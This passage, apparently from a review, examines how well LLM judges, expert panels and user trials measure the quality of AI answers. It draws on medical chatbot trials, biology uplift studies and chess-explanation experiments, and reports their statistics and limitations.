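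Agreement can also look good because nearly every answer gets the same score, as with Anna and Ben. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, studied four models' advice on 30 business scenarios. An automated scoring system, validated by people, rated the advice on four criteria, including actionability and adherence to the scenario's constraints. Clearing up ambiguities in the manager's request improved the advice, most of all its adherence to the constraints.

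The actionability scores clustered near the top of the scale, so a language model judge could match most of them by giving every answer full marks. It would then miss any plan that nobody could carry out. The model can check from the text whether a plan stays within a stated budget, but whether a manager could carry it out depends on staff, habits and office politics that the scenario may not mention.

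### Correcting the judge with a few expert scores

If experts have scored a random sample, researchers can use it to correct the judge's average as well as to tune the judge. The method is called *prediction-powered inference*, and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in the journal Science in 2023. The basic version is:

corrected average = judge's average on all answers + average of (expert score − judge score) on the sample

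Suppose a judge passes 900 of 1,000 answers, or 90%. Experts read a random sample of 100, of which the judge passed 93. They reject five of those 93 but accept one of the seven that the judge failed, so they pass 89. This is four points below the judge's pass rate on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 answers is 90 − 4 = 86%.

Without the judge, the researchers would have reported the experts' 89%. But the judge passed 93% of the sample and only 90% of the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to be a little easy. The corrected figure takes this into account. It is also somewhat more precise, because its variance is roughly:

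(variance of judge's scores ÷ number of answers) + (variance of expert–judge differences ÷ size of sample)

With 1,000 answers, the first part is tiny. The second depends on how often the experts and the judge disagree. They disagreed on six answers in 100, and the 95% confidence interval is about 81% to 91%. The experts' scores alone would give an interval of about 83% to 95%.

The improvement is modest, and a poor judge can eliminate it. If the judge and the experts had disagreed on 14 answers, with the same net difference of four points, the margin of error would have been about 7.5 points, compared with about 6 for the experts alone. Later versions of the method address this by giving a weak judge less weight.

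The correction also treats the experts' scores as the truth. If the experts and the judge all accept an outdated drug dose, their scores do not differ, so the correction is zero.

### A company tests its own product

Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, applied this method to a commercial product. Both work for Redpine, a Swedish company whose service lets AI models search more than 20 million scientific articles. They had Claude Opus 5 answer 179 medical questions, once with only ordinary web search and once with both web search and Redpine's service. Each question had a reference answer with two to four required claims. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each answer stated, contradicted or didn't address each claim.

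The answers contained 70.2% of the required claims with web search alone and 80.1% with Redpine, a gain of 10.0 points before rounding. Three specialists then labelled some of these answers without knowing which system had produced them.

| Source of the estimate | Questions | Gain from Redpine, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 179 | 10.0 | 5.8 to 14.2 |
| Three experts | 22 | 24.9 | 11.6 to 38.2 |
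| Model judge, same questions as the experts | 22 | 29.9 | Not reported |
| Judge corrected with expert labels | 179 | 15.5 | −1.9 to 33.0 |

On the 22 questions, the experts found a gain of 24.9 points for Redpine, smaller than the judge's 29.9. Both figures are higher than the judge's overall gain of 10.0 points because these questions were unusually favourable to Redpine.

It is therefore odd that the correction raised the estimate from 10.0 to 15.5. The weighting of the questions probably explains this. On 88 of the 179 questions, the judge found no difference between the two sets of answers. A random choice of 22 questions would have included about 11 of these, but the experts labelled only two, even counting 18 extra questions that each went to one expert. Each of the two therefore counts as 44 questions in the corrected estimate. If the experts saw a gain of 20 points on just one of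 them, the estimate would rise by about five points.

The interval is very wide for the same reason, running from a slight loss to a gain of a third. The expert labels are compatible with the judge's estimate but add little information about the size of the gain. Labelling more of the 88 questions would have helped much more than labelling more questions on which the judge had already found a large difference.

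The experts' labels were also too inconsistent. Before the experts began, Dorm and Vesterbacka set minimum levels of agreement that the panel had to reach before they would call the judge adequate: an alpha of 0.80 on whether an answer stated a claim, and 0.667 when contradictions counted as a separate category. The experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49. Agreement was fairly good on sepsis (0.75) but poor on immune diseases of the nervous system (0.23). The company reported this and declined to call the judge adequate, which illustrates why it helps to set the rules in advance.

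The judge did well by other measures. It agreed with the majority of experts on 90% of claims, excluding ten on which the experts were tied. In the fairer comparison with one expert at a time, its average kappa was 0.59, compared with 0.48 between pairs of experts. The judge was therefore closer to the panel's common view than a typical member was, perhaps because it applied the reference answers more consistently. Dorm and Vesterbacka rightly describe this as agreement with a noisy panel, not evidence that the judge is superior.

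The company wrote every question from a paper in its own collection, so the test measures how much the service helps when it is known to hold a relevant paper. More expert labelling would not correct for this. A doctor whose questions fall outside the collection might gain less. The judge estimated a gain of 14.6 points for questions from paywalled papers and 6.7 for questions from freely available ones. Outsiders can recalculate the 10.0 from the published questions, answers and judge's verdicts, but they cannot recalculate the 15.5 because the company has not published the experts' labels.

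### What a reference answer does for a judge

Model judges work best when someone has written down the right answer. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, including essays, translations and short answers in science. Two fairly cheap models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and then graded all the answers with the exams' scoring guides.

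Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of judge explained only 0.2%. More expensive models gave almost the same scores as cheaper ones. Longer reasoning made a judge more consistent when it graded the same answer twice, but hardly changed its average score.

Lin then removed parts of the scoring guides for 12 of the questions. When Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer, the judges were as reliable as before (an ICC of 0.888, compared with 0.880 earlier). When Lin removed the official answer too, the ICC fell to 0.628, scores rose by about seven points out of 100, and reasoning effort began to affect the scores.

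A panel of three doctors could therefore make good use of their limited time by writing and checking 40 reference answers once. A language model judge could then use those answers to score every new model. But a mistake in a reference answer, like those the physicists found when they audited benchmarks, would affect every model's score.

Lin's study had no human graders, so it shows that the judges agreed with each other but not whether teachers would have given the same marks. The judges passed two easy checks, giving blank answer sheets zero every time and the official answers an average of 99%. A fluent answer with one dangerous mistake is a much harder test, and model judges often failed it in the experiment by Farrow's team.

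### When several judges agree

Researchers sometimes use two or three model judges to guard against the faults of one. This helps if the judges make different mistakes, but models learn from much of the same text and may make the same ones.

*Before You Continue* (2026), which tests whether chat assistants notice time-sensitive safety problems, shows why agreement between model judges is weak evidence that their labels are correct. Two model judges labelled the same 986 answers and agreed on whether the assistant had caught the problem in 96.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.93. On another part of the test, one person checked a sample of the recorded labels, most of which came from model judging, and the kappa between the person's labels and the recorded ones was only 0.53. The two figures come from different answers, so some of the gap may reflect harder cases, and the person may also have made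 mistakes.

A small human check can overturn a study's main pattern. *DelegationBench* (2026) examines when AI agents should ask permission before acting. At first, it used a strict automatic rule to judge whether two actions were equivalent. Under that rule, models that scored high on one measure of their behaviour tended to score low on a second (rank correlation −0.76).

Two reviewers then checked 200 actions. Correcting the scores with their labels shrank the correlation to −0.21 using one reviewer's judgements and −0.39 using the other's. The strict rule had rejected some actions that people considered equivalent. The reviewers checked only 14 to 18 actions per model, so the corrected scores were too imprecise to rank the models. The labels showed that the original pattern was unsafe to rely on, but could not establish the true one.

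### Judging without a right answer

Answers are hardest to judge when no reference answer exists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research, using the preferences of ten researchers in the field in place of a reference answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from a different pair agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% among judgements that the researchers described as strongly confident after discussion. The team kept only confident judgements in which the two proposals differed by at least two points out of five, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This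 left 92 pairs of proposals, on which the team estimates that other researchers would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time. Most of the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, which is too wide to rank the models reliably. The test is also weak evidence about ordinary proposals, because the team deliberately chose pairs on which people were likely to agree.

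The models had the researchers' general scoring guide, but a description of a good proposal helps much less than an official answer. As in Lin's experiment, reasoning effort mattered when the models had no answer to compare with. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort level and 60% at its highest.

Some of the models' faults have simple remedies. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability of preferring one by as much as 25 percentage points, so they averaged the results over both orders. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions in the guide not to. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. This large gain comes from a small sample and would need testing on new pairs.

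A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side in *TASTE* had a fair chance. The researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. Another reader asked whether models would do better if they could debate one another, as the researchers had.

Discussion can remove some errors. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the researchers' conversations and found that 17% of disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal. A second model might also catch a misreading. But another 23% came from different expectations about the research itself, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. Neither a longer discussion nor a better judge can settle these disagreements with much confidence until someone runs the experiment.

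## Do high ratings predict what happens when ordinary people use the answers?

Researchers can test advice for the public more directly than a panel can by giving people a chatbot and recording what they decide or manage to do with its help. Many people already use chatbots this way. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models advise patients on the urgency of their symptoms, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

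Few trials that test how people use a model's answers also have a panel rate those answers. Most of the evidence on whether ratings predict outcomes is therefore indirect, and comes from comparing how well a model does alone with how well people do when they use it.

### The Oxford trial

The most detailed comparison in health care is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026). The team, mostly from the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked them to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered.

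Two small panels set the reference answers. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors then read the scenarios and suggested possible diagnoses, which the team combined into a list of relevant conditions. A response counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the list.

The team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and collected 60 answers per model for each scenario.

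On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which works out to at most about 48% of its responses. The chatbots made no significant difference to whether people chose the right course of action. Across all groups, people chose correctly 43% of the time and tended to underestimate how urgent their situation was.

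The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% slightly exaggerates the problem. An answer counted if it included one relevant condition, so listing more conditions gave more chances of including one, and participants listed just 1.33 on average. The gap was also much smaller for choosing the right course of action, the decision that matters most to a patient. The models alone recommended the right one in 56.3% of cases, and people using them chose it in fewer than 44.2%. For Llama 3, the difference between the model and its users was not statistically significant.

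A panel could have found much of this second problem by reading the answers. The models identified what might be wrong with the patient but often gave bad advice about what to do, and a specialist who scored the diagnosis and the advice separately would have noticed. A panel that scored only whether an answer named a plausible illness would have rated the answers far too highly.

### Where the information went missing

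The team searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where people lost the benefit of the models' knowledge.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the user's final response | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

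The first drop, of about 26 percentage points on average, happened because the models no longer had a doctor's complete description. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Several users mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

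The models made mistakes of their own. In two of the 30 conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, a model focused on a term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

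The second drop was larger. Even when a model had mentioned a relevant condition, at least half of the users failed to name one in their final response. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final responses, 38.7% were correct, so users did barely better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

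An expert panel can easily miss this second problem. A doctor who reads a list of three possible causes can see which one fits the symptoms, and if the rubric gives points for mentioning a haemorrhage, an answer that lists it will get them. The patient lacks the doctor's knowledge and may choose the least frightening explanation or the one that sounds most certain. One participant explained a decision by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

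Language models could not replace the users either. The team ran 300 further conversations in which a model played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their success rate in a scenario was unrelated to that of real people. They predicted people's choices of action slightly better. Their behaviour was also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

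The team paid participants £2.25 each to pretend to be ill. Someone with a real headache might describe it better because they can feel it, or worse because they are frightened. They might also try harder to find out what is wrong. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that a model's knowledge doesn't automatically reach its users, but weaker evidence about how often real patients would make the wrong decision.

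### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now out of date. They expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using those models would benefit.

They might, because a model that asks about missing symptoms could reduce the first drop, and one that explains which possibility is most likely and what to do about it could reduce the second. *CARE-Bench* argues that the best reply to a vague description of symptoms may be to ask for specific information and add a brief safety warning. A long answer that mixes home remedies, emergency warnings and questions can leave the reader unsure what to do first. But a panel that scores single answers for completeness will probably prefer the long one.

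A trial of a later model, DeepSeek, could help to settle this question. According to a registration listed by Syfrah, participants read one of 48 short health scenarios, guess the cause and choose how urgently to seek care. They then use either DeepSeek or a search engine and answer again. Because everyone answers twice, the researchers can see how often people corrected a mistake or abandoned a good decision after using the tool, whereas the Oxford trial could only compare groups.

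Tests without people are quicker to run on new models, but their results depend heavily on how researchers set them up. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) put the same medical cases to models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, varying the wording of the question and the required form of the reply. It also re-examined an earlier study's finding that a health chatbot had underestimated 51.6% of emergencies. That figure came from 33 failures in 64 attempts, which covered only four cases in 16 versions each.

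### When knowing is not enough

Some advice is hard to use even when the reader fully understands it, because it takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research organisation Active Site of whether models help beginners with laboratory work. Governments and AI companies want to know this because people could misuse the same skills to cause harm.

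The trial ran in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no language models, while 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core workflow of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the estimate of the effect is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

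Some results suggested that the models helped people make progress. Beginners did best at growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. In a combined analysis of all the tasks, planned only after seeing how few people had finished, the team estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

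A companion study to this trial came close to directly testing whether experts can predict how useful a model will be. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core workflow, or about nine and 21 people. The actual numbers were five and four. The experts overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much the models would help, though the trial was too small to rule out a large benefit. They were predicting trial results rather than rating particular answers, but a panel that scores an answer for actionability makes a similar prediction about each reader.

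Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Videos can show things that are hard to explain in writing, such as how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like.

Hong and colleagues point out that earlier public studies of this kind mostly looked at written plans and searches for information. Specialists can rate a plan without anyone carrying it out, but a sound plan may still fail when a beginner tries it. The few earlier studies of hands-on work were small or short.

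### When the answer is the result

Models of the same generation helped people a great deal on tasks that can be done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), beginners worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with models also beat experts without them on three of the four question sets with expert scores.

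The difference between the two studies makes sense because many of the computer tasks were multiple-choice questions, which a beginner could get right by copying a model's correct answer without understanding it. Nobody in the laboratory could succeed by copying an answer. Expert ratings of a model's text should therefore predict its usefulness better when the text is the finished product, such as a translation or a letter, than when somebody has to act on it.

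Even on these tasks, the models often scored higher alone than the beginners who were using them. Some participants must have failed to ask for the right thing or overruled a correct answer, much as the Oxford participants did. The sample was fairly small, since ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks and another 47 did the programming ones.

### Can users tell which answers helped them?

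Specialists may not find it easy to predict what will help a reader, and the evidence suggests that readers' own ratings are not a reliable guide either.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested this by teaching people two chess tactics. Participants solved practice puzzles, and an assistant recommended the best move after each mistake. One group got no explanation. A second got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third got a reusable one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", meaning the pawn attacks both pieces at once. Everyone then solved new puzzles without help.

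The researchers scored each puzzle by this formula:

score = 1 ÷ √(number of moves × number of seconds)

People who had received the useful explanations averaged 0.129 on the test, the score for solving a two-move puzzle without mistakes in 30 seconds. Those who had received the empty ones averaged 0.102, equivalent to taking 48 seconds. The difference was statistically significant. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they said they were or how well they rated the assistant's explanations of its moves. The group with useful explanations gave them slightly lower marks for explanatory power.

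The result needs some caution because the useful explanations were not significantly better than no explanation, which averaged 0.110. The team also discarded 44% of the test attempts because people had not finished, had taken too long or had made too many mistakes. This left 208 attempts from only 70 people. The team discarded similar shares from each group, so the exclusions probably didn't create the difference.

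In an older study, *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had students rate explanations of simple AI models' decisions from 1 to 7. One model, for example, classified film reviews as positive or negative, and students predicted whether its decision would change if someone altered the review. This study also found no evidence that students predicted better after seeing explanations they had rated highly.

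They also stress that they had not ruled out a connection. For the film reviews, an extra point on the rating scale could go with anything from a fall of 2.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.2 in the share of correct predictions. At the top of that range, an explanation rated 6 would go with a success rate about 20 percentage points higher than one rated 2, which would make the ratings quite useful.

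In both studies, the users themselves gave the ratings. Specialists might do better in some respects, since a chess coach would see that "This move is the most advantageous" teaches nothing. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) offers some evidence of this from medicine. Five physicians who rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions found clear differences between the models and put ChatGPT first for accuracy and completeness, while ten lay people rated all the models favourably and hardly distinguished between them. Lay ratings therefore can't replace expert ones, and neither can replace measuring what people do with the answers.

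### Expert ratings and patients' experience

Two studies of serious illness collected both expert ratings and evidence of what happened when people used the answers. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in Patients* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) began with an expert panel and ended with a trial. The patients had chronic kidney disease and were on dialysis, so they had to limit potassium, phosphorus and fluids while taking many drugs.

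In October 2024, the team asked four models 60 questions from a Korean online forum for people with kidney disease. Five kidney doctors rated the answers on diagnosis, five pharmacists rated those on medication, and five dietitians rated those on diet. GPT-4o scored highest, with 3.60 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.67 for safety, although its lead over Gemini was not significant. Answers from other forum members averaged 2.49 for accuracy. GPT-4o's answers were also the easiest to read, so the team used the model to build two chatbots.

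Both chatbots could look up the same medical guidelines, but only one also used the patient's own test results and medication. When a patient asked about eating bananas, the general chatbot said they are high in potassium and that people with kidney disease should limit them. The personalised one first asked for the patient's latest potassium level and, because it was high, advised against bananas and suggested other foods, with portion sizes. Specialists could reasonably call both answers correct, but only the personalised chatbot told this patient what to eat.

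In late 2025, the team randomly assigned 45 patients to one of the chatbots or to their usual care, and 42 completed the four-week trial. The main outcome was how much more information patients felt they needed, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (urgently needed).

| Felt need for information after four weeks | Personalised chatbot | General chatbot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| About medication | 2.93 | 3.86 | 3.71 |
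| About diet | 2.93 | 3.86 | 3.57 |

Neither version of the chatbot built on the panel's preferred model did significantly better than usual care, though the version given information about the patient did significantly better than the general one. The groups didn't differ in knowledge of the disease, confidence in managing it or adherence to treatment.

These results are preliminary. Each group had only 14 people, and those with the general chatbot started with the least need for information about medication, which left more room for an increase. Patients may also feel a greater need for information because they have learned what to ask. In both chatbot groups, the average and standard deviation for medication are identical to those for diet. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to patients rating the two topics similarly, but correlated ratings don't necessarily have equal averages, so the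 figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

Patients' ratings did not show which chatbot had worked better. On average, they rated the general chatbot slightly higher for usability, trust and quality of information, but none of these differences was significant.

However, the panel was right about one important weakness. All the models got their lowest ratings for answers about diet, the topic patients asked the chatbots about most. Diet accounted for about 30% of their 691 questions, and eight of the nine patients interviewed called it their most important concern. But only the dietitians rated these answers, so the low ratings may just mean that they were stricter than the doctors and pharmacists.

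After experts rated models' answers about neuromyelitis optica, a rare disease of the optic nerves and spinal cord, Li and colleagues tested the three highest-rated models with ten hospital patients. Each patient asked the models two questions of their own and rated their satisfaction with the answers.

| Average score out of 5 | Qwen-3.5-plus | DeepSeek-3.2 | Gemini-3.1-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: accuracy | 3.85 | 3.78 | 3.97 |
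| Experts: safety | 3.93 | 3.97 | 3.98 |
| Experts: completeness | 4.12 | 3.92 | 3.60 |
| Experts: humanity | 4.50 | 3.95 | 3.43 |
| Patients: satisfaction | 4.40 | 3.75 | 3.55 |

The model that the experts considered most accurate and safest came last with the patients. The patients' order matched the order of the experts' scores for completeness and for humanity, meaning regard for the patient's feelings. These matches are weak evidence, because three models can finish in only six orders. If the experts' five criteria were independent, at least one would match the patients' order by chance about 60% of the time. Still, it is plausible that patients noticed kindness and detail more than accuracy, which they mostly could not judge.

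Patients also asked more often about how the disease would develop, which was the subject of about half of their questions and six of the panel's 20. A model that explains treatment well but handles a frightening prognosis clumsily would have looked better to the panel than to the patients. Nobody measured whether patients understood the answers or did anything differently afterwards, so the study compares only the opinions of the panel and the patients.

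### Are the experts right about the text?

A defender of expert panels could reply that most of these trials test how people use the model, not the quality of its answers. A user who leaves out a symptom or drops a laboratory sample can get a bad result even if the specialists judged the model's text correctly.

A panel's high rating can be correct even when people do badly with the answer. When the Oxford team gave the models complete scenarios, the models nearly always named a relevant condition, and a panel would have been right to praise them for that. No panel could have known from the text how many beginners would mishandle laboratory equipment. It would also be unfair to call an answer wrong because somebody ignored it.

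Panels and users usually read different texts, though the reply assumes they read the same one. A panel reads the answer to a clear, complete question, often one that specialists chose or wrote. The Oxford participants asked vaguer questions and got different answers, and about three in ten of their conversations contained no mention of a relevant condition. Even a panel's correct ratings are therefore weak evidence about the answers users get. In the laboratory trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials for one task, a fault that specialists could have found by reading the participants' conversations.

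Some failures that look like the user's fault also start with the answer. If an answer gives several possible explanations without making clear which is most likely, a lay reader will predictably choose badly. A panel that rates actionability should give such an answer a lower score. In the chess experiment, the explanations were fixed in advance and participants had no conversation with the model, yet the wording still affected how well they played.

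Panels can deal with part of this problem by rating real conversations. Researchers could give 40 lay people a scenario each, let them use the chatbot, and record what they decide. The experts would then judge the model's answer to the full scenario, its answers to the person's own messages, and the person's final decision. If the answer to the full scenario is good but the answers to the person's messages are bad, the model probably needs to ask more questions. If both are good but the decision is bad, it needs to explain its advice more clearly. Forty conversations should be enough to find the common failures.

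What a panel can support depends on what it has read, and some claims need evidence of another kind.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model's answers to these questions are correct | Expert ratings, checked against current sources |
| The model gives correct answers to questions as people really ask them | Expert ratings of real conversations |
| Readers can tell what to do | A test in which readers explain or carry out the advice |
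| People make better decisions with the chatbot than without it | A trial with a control group |

Most panel studies provide evidence only for the first claim, but that evidence is still useful, particularly when the panel rates an answer badly. If specialists correctly find that an answer recommends a lethal dose, nobody needs a trial to show that following it would be dangerous. When the panel rates an answer highly, researchers still need to test what happens when patients use the model, because a patient may never receive that answer, or may receive it and choose the wrong part of it.
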